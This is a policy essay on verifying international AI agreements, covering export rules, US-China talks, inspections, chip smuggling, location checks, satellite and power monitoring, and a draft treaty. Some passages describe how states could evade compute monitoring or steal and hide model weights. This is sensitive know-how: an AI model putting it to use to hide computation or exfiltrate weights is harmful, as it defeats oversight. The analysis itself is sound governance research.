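A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 comes closer to regulating what chips do. Until then, US export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting its chips to a customer, even if shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a licence. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because BIS had decided in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an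 export.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

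Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined computing power of data centres linked to work as one. The limit also covers later changes of use, so an operator that adds Chinese customers after buying its chips may need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

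The licence requirement depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it receives. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tells data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. A Chinese company needs a licence only if its computing exceeds the threshold, regardless of which model it trains or runs.

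The one exception is for commercial recommender systems like those that online shops and social media companies use. An operator that relies on this exception is claiming something about its workload, which ownership checks can't confirm. The methods in earlier sections could confirm it, because a recommender system and a large language model are quite different programs.

BIS also helped negotiate agreements to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its annual report describes these agreements as having "strong security conditions". Such conditions can protect chips from theft or diversion without identifying which model the chips are running.

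Domestic regulation has a similar gap. Ansari found that the EU's AI law, the revoked US order on AI and Britain's voluntary system all relied on developers' own figures for computing power. None had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are now talking about AI, but they haven't got as far as inspections. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. China had not yet said whether it accepted.

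The governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel later that month. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of a public discussion, was referring to a formal bilateral dialogue and an emergency channel. A channel of this kind carries only what a government decides to report. Neither arrangement, as publicly described, gives one country's inspectors access to the other's AI workloads.

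American negotiators also kept export controls on chips out of the September talks. Belfield's plan relies on offering China chips in return for inspections, which the United States can't do while it refuses to discuss the controls. China would have to accept foreign inspectors without getting the concession it has sought most consistently.

Mistrust between the US and China extends well beyond chips. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe accusations of AI theft alongside shared concerns such as cybersecurity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the contest over AI leaves the talks vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends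 narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls.

That pressure might lead China to negotiate, but it could also make Chinese officials see an inspection as another way to hold the country back. The Soviet case offers some support for both views. The Soviet refusal to allow inspections lasted through decades of pressure, then ended within a few years.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other scholars, published a joint paper on verification that covers three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It also discusses how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both trust, but it doesn't commit either government to anything. The group says the mechanisms vary in maturity and expects practical arrangements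 to require more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

A joint experiment would be a modest next step. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. For AI, the two countries could put taps on one rack in each country, run a model whose weights are already public and exchange the recorded hashes. Neither would risk revealing a secret model, and each would learn whether the other's equipment worked.

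### How soon inspectors could do this

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that AI training will spread across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses.

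Ansari, who is more doubtful, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature. By the estimate quoted earlier, they would need up to four years of development and another four to spread. Ansari also warns that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that the time left for this is shrinking.

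The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Ansari's long timetable is for mechanisms inside new chips, whereas Harack and colleagues' scheme puts separate devices into existing data centres. If those devices work at full scale and hosts admit them, M can be verified without waiting for a new generation of chips.

The pilots so far are small. Amodo is building a replay system with network taps on one rack of H200 chips, less than a thousandth of the example cluster. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells no finished inspection system, but it is developing the technology and so benefits if people believe verification is possible. This makes the hostile tests at Lucid's site especially valuable.

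Inspectors could check plans, count chips and watch entrances within about two years, but these steps reveal the least about the model. A replay facility that both governments trust would take longer. An agreement could begin with the simple steps, as long as nobody presents a chip count as proof that a particular model is running.

### The host's fear of espionage

A government asked to admit inspectors to its most valuable data centres can reasonably fear that the inspections will be used for spying. In 1999, American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's leaders.

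The equipment inspectors bring is probably a greater danger to the host than anything they see, because a rigged tap or current sensor would stay in place for years. The site plans are also sensitive, because a map of the power feeds, cooling and cable routes would help someone sabotage the data centre. The host can't take that knowledge back if relations worsen.

The host could check the verifier's equipment using a method from arms control. The verifier brings ten identical devices, the host picks one at random to install, and the host's engineers take some of the others apart. To be sure that the host installs a rigged device, the verifier would have to rig all ten, so the engineers would be examining rigged devices too. This works best for simple devices, since the engineers could miss a malicious circuit inside a modern chip.

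Each side would also have to admit the other's inspectors. To inspect a Chinese cluster, the American government would have to let Chinese inspectors into American clusters, probably over the objections of the companies that own them. Even companies in the same country find this kind of access difficult to arrange. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, which anyone can already use.

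Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Hashes, joint lotteries and one-line reports ease it by letting inspectors learn whether M answered without learning what M is. They can't hide the site's existence and layout, which inspectors have to know to do their work.

A host can reduce the remaining risk by keeping declared clusters away from its military and intelligence facilities, so that a visit exposes as little as possible. Inspectors should welcome this, because it gives the host fewer excuses to refuse access. But it also means that inspectors will never enter the sites where a government does its most secret AI work.

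## Undeclared sites and copies of the weights

Even a perfect inspection of the example data centre can't rule out that M is also running somewhere else. Copying M doesn't change its hash or break any seals at the original site. A thief could copy the terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or an employee could carry them out on a disk.

To prove that M runs nowhere else, a verifier would have to search every building in the world that could hold a few AI chips, including secret military sites. Realistically, it can only estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. That estimate gives an upper limit on how much work hidden copies could do, but it can't rule out that a hidden copy exists.

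### One rack is enough

Training M takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If M uses 100 billion weights per token and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

One Nvidia H100 that sustains 800 trillion operations a second would need about 710 years, so the developer would need about 2,600 of them to finish in 100 days.

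Running M mainly requires enough memory to hold it. Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips. At 200 gigabytes per chip, a rack has 14.4 terabytes of memory, and M takes up one terabyte. The rack has only 0.07 percent as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster. At the traffic assumed earlier, 100,000 requests a day for every eight chips, the rack could answer 900,000 requests a day, which is plenty for a team of hackers or weapons designers. A smaller team could manage with one eight-chip server.

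A search that found every large site would therefore make it hard to secretly train a model as capable as M, but it could still miss a thousand running copies of M.

### Production and sales records

The search for undeclared sites can start at the chip factories, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. If every chip had a serial number and every owner reported each transfer, the records could reveal even one missing chip, but real records are much less effective.

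The best evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collected indictments and press investigations. The chips allegedly diverted by the end of 2025 had the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. After allowing for false allegations and undiscovered cases, the study estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, with a similarly wide range.

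These ranges are wide mainly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown. Epoch AI assumed it was about a quarter but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It had no direct measurement and drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Large numbers of chips can go missing even when their sales are documented. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would fill half the example cluster. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. In another case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company.

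Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the routes afterwards. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Journalists have found much smaller cases, including a student who moved six chips, but they found many of them by talking to sellers, who can trade these chips legally inside China and want customers to find them. A government that hides a rack to run M has no reason to advertise it. Records alone probably reveal gaps of a thousand chips or more, but someone still has to follow up on them. One order of about 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips among the alleged diversions.

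American sales records also miss chips that China makes itself or buys elsewhere. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has helped produce over three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of US rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that China would make more than 70 percent of its semiconductor supply chain self-sufficient by 2028. If that happens, a verifier will need records from Chinese factories.

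Instead of counting AI chips, an inspectorate might count the high-bandwidth memory that most of them use. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that some newer designs rely on SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. A count of high-bandwidth memory would miss those chips.

### Location checks

Chips could also help to show where they are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists automatic location tracking among the methods that depend on the hardware. In one version, a server at a known place times how long the chip takes to sign and return a random number, as it would for attestation. Since no signal travels faster than light,

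maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the request comes from at most 600 kilometres away. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't show where the chip is.

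This method can locate a single chip without an inspector, and it doesn't have to reveal the exact building. But it depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key, as researchers have done with attestation keys, could use it to answer challenges from Malaysia while the chip worked in China.

An operator can also keep a hidden chip offline. The verifier would notice that the chip wasn't responding, but chips also stop responding for ordinary reasons. If 1 percent of the example cluster's chips broke down permanently each year, the operator would have 1,000 broken chips to report and could add 72 working ones to the list. To rule this out, the verifier would have to see every chip on the list destroyed.

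### Satellite images, electricity and heat

Satellites can photograph a large data centre's construction, substations and cooling equipment. Analysts already use such images to track the growth of the biggest known sites and estimate their power from the cooling units. Astral Codex Ten argues that most AI chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant generates, so a government would struggle to hide them.

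Smaller sites are much less distinctive, because many factories use about as much power as 10,000 chips. Satellite images could plausibly reveal a new, purpose-built site with tens of thousands of chips, but they could easily miss chips installed inside an old factory. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods.

Satellites are more useful for checking a shutdown, because the verifier already knows where to look. If a data centre is supposed to be off, warm cooling units are good evidence that it isn't. David (in Somerville) expects a treaty made today to pause training would probably rely on satellites as well as inspectors, because the technical tools aren't ready.

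Records from the electricity grid could reveal smaller sites. A warehouse that steadily draws a megawatt, enough for 1,000 chips, might attract attention if the verifier could see its bills and ask what it does. But a foreign government controls those bills, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. Heat is harder to conceal because nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, but many ordinary buildings also give off heat.

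A 72-chip rack draws roughly 72 kilowatts plus cooling, which is less than many large supermarkets use. It could also sit in an ordinary data centre, where nobody outside would notice the extra load.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

A person who knows about a hidden rack can reveal it, however little power it uses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, and intelligence agencies may be able to act without the other state's consent. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods would work. For whistleblowers, success depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

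The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of talking within a year, a training project of 500 people has a 99 percent chance of being exposed that year. A team of ten running one stolen model has about a 10 percent chance, and the figure could be far lower because a state would choose the ten for their loyalty and watch them closely. The risk that someone talks is therefore a better safeguard against secret training than against a secret copy.

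IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. Such monitoring might find a single rack through an intercepted message or a hacked network, but an agency can't tell how many racks it has missed. The agency may also refuse to explain a finding if doing so would expose its source.

The table gives rough estimates of what each method could find.

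| Method | Smallest site it might plausibly reveal | How one rack running M could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | About 1,000 chips | Someone buys the chips in small lots through resellers |
| Location checks | One chip, if it answers | The chips stay offline and the owner reports them as dead |
| Satellite images | Tens of thousands of chips in a new building | The rack sits in an existing building |
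| Power and heat data | 1,000 to 10,000 chips | The rack draws no more than a shop |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | One rack | Only a few loyal people know about it |

### Estimates of unmonitored compute

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a 2029 deal between the United States and China, gives the most detailed estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. The optimistic end of the project's 80 percent confidence interval for the unmonitored share of the world's computing is 0.1 percent.

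These estimates assume that chip designers and factories remain few and in countries that the US and Chinese governments control or can pressure. They also assume that most of the chips outside giant data centres can be traced through customer records. Finally, both governments have to order the factories to supply only licensed customers and let the other side's auditors check that they comply.

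The optimistic figure of 0.1 percent looks hard to achieve given the smuggling data. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's total, which puts the total near 22 million at the end of 2025. Megaspeed's missing chips alone, at 111,000 H100-equivalents, would be 0.5 percent of that total, five times the optimistic figure.

Plan A's supporters can reasonably reply that smugglers hid these chips from the US government, not necessarily from China's, so many may sit in ordinary Chinese data centres that China could declare under a deal. They can also reply that the stock of chips is growing fast. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and everything smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up only 0.3 percent of that. Old chips also go out of use, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production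 Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years.

But the first reply depends on China's honesty, which is what the verifier wants to check. A government that planned to cheat could leave some smuggled chips off its list, and American records would not show where they were. The second reply holds only if the smuggling of newer chips doesn't grow along with the stock.

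One branch of Plan A assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's computing power. Plan A argues that such a project would progress slowly because computing power drives AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That argument applies to developing new models, but it is little reassurance about copies of M. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for M and some users' text. If only 0.1 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, and they had as much memory per unit of computing as H100s, they could hold 12,500 copies of M, as many as the whole example cluster runs.

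A cheater may not need a secret site. Dean and Larsen allow for a 6 percent error in companies' declared computing, four times the 1.5 percent hidden at undeclared sites, so more work could go unnoticed inside declared data centres than outside them.

### When an owner suspects theft

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that security at the leading AI companies is far too weak to withstand determined attacks by hostile states, and describes insiders as a big problem. An owner of M who fears that its weights have been stolen should start with its own records, which may show who opened the weight file and how much data left the building.

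A slow theft can easily go unnoticed in the records. Copying M out over three weeks takes 0.55 megabytes a second. The example cluster produces about 15 million tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, or roughly 3 gigabytes a second, so the theft would add about 0.02 percent to the outgoing traffic. An employee who carried the weights out on a disk would leave no trace in the traffic.

If the suspect offers a public service, the owner can send it prompts and compare the answers with M's, or check them for a fingerprint that the owner planted in M. If the suspect publishes its weights, the owner can compare them with M's. A thief who uses M privately avoids both tests. The owner then has only circumstantial evidence, such as a sudden jump in the suspect's abilities, unexplained chip purchases or a report from an informant.

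Even a match on a public service has other possible explanations. The suspect may have trained its own model on M's answers, or both companies may have used the same data. Suppose the owner puts the chance of theft at 5 percent before the test, and a match is fifty times as likely if the suspect stole M as if it did not. The match raises the probability of theft to about 72 percent. This might justify an investigation or refusing an export licence, but a court would want more evidence.

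Other people also have reason to doubt the owner, because it could have searched for prompts that made the two models look alike. To address this, the owner can commit to a set of secret prompts before it tests anyone's model, for instance by giving their hash to a third party. When it makes an accusation, it reveals the prompts so that others can repeat the test. Suspects can then recognise those prompts, so the owner needs a new set for the next case.

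Direct proof requires the suspect's file or a recording of what its chips computed, and both are inside a site the owner can't enter. The owner's government could ask for an inspection, but the suspect could move M to another building before anyone arrived. If the suspect eventually agreed to delete M, nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy, because one could remain on a disk stored elsewhere after the servers were erased.

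Preventing someone from copying the weights is much easier than finding a copy. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's data centres would limit bandwidth so severely that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search everyone who entered or left for storage devices. These measures don't help if a copy was taken before they began or if the owner has already published the weights.

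### What the 2025 draft treaty demands

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, goes much further than counting large data centres and proposes banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using most of the methods described above, along with mandatory reporting and challenge inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

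The draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. M's training, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would be 18 times the upper limit.

The chip limit is low enough to obstruct secret training, but M fits on 16 H100s, so anyone with a stolen copy could run it without exceeding the limit. The draft is meant to stop the development of more capable AI while keeping current applications available, so copies of existing models aren't its main target.

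Small sites could also combine their chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but ten such sites working together would need about 90 days if the links between them caused no delay. In practice, slow links would lengthen the training, though low-communication training reduces the delay. The training would still be illegal, but no site would have enough chips to require monitoring.

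In the discussion of *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one commenter argues that inspectors won't see classified sites at all and that national security agencies will resist giving up control. Another replies that chip tracking can keep significant numbers of chips out of such sites, and that other states can punish a government that refuses access to the sites they know about. This reply is reasonable for a site with thousands of chips, but not for a single rack, which chip tracking could easily miss.

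The search would also be intrusive. A university with three eight-chip servers might have to move them into a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews and intelligence work could focus on them. That makes the search manageable, but governments would be watching a whole profession. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could concentrate power and hinder innovation, which is one reason they confine their own proposals to large-scale computing.

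*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that the political will for its draft treaty doesn't yet exist and that better AI methods would weaken the treaty. If training a dangerous model takes fewer operations each year, the permitted number of unmonitored chips has to fall as well. Plan A has the same problem but is meant to end within a decade or two. The draft treaty might have to last for several decades, and a hidden stock of chips that is tolerable for ten years may not be tolerable for that long.

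Enforcement makes a mistake more serious. The draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions, but allows members to disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those fail. A government might then have to decide whether to act against another state based only on an informant's report and a satellite image showing that a building is warm.
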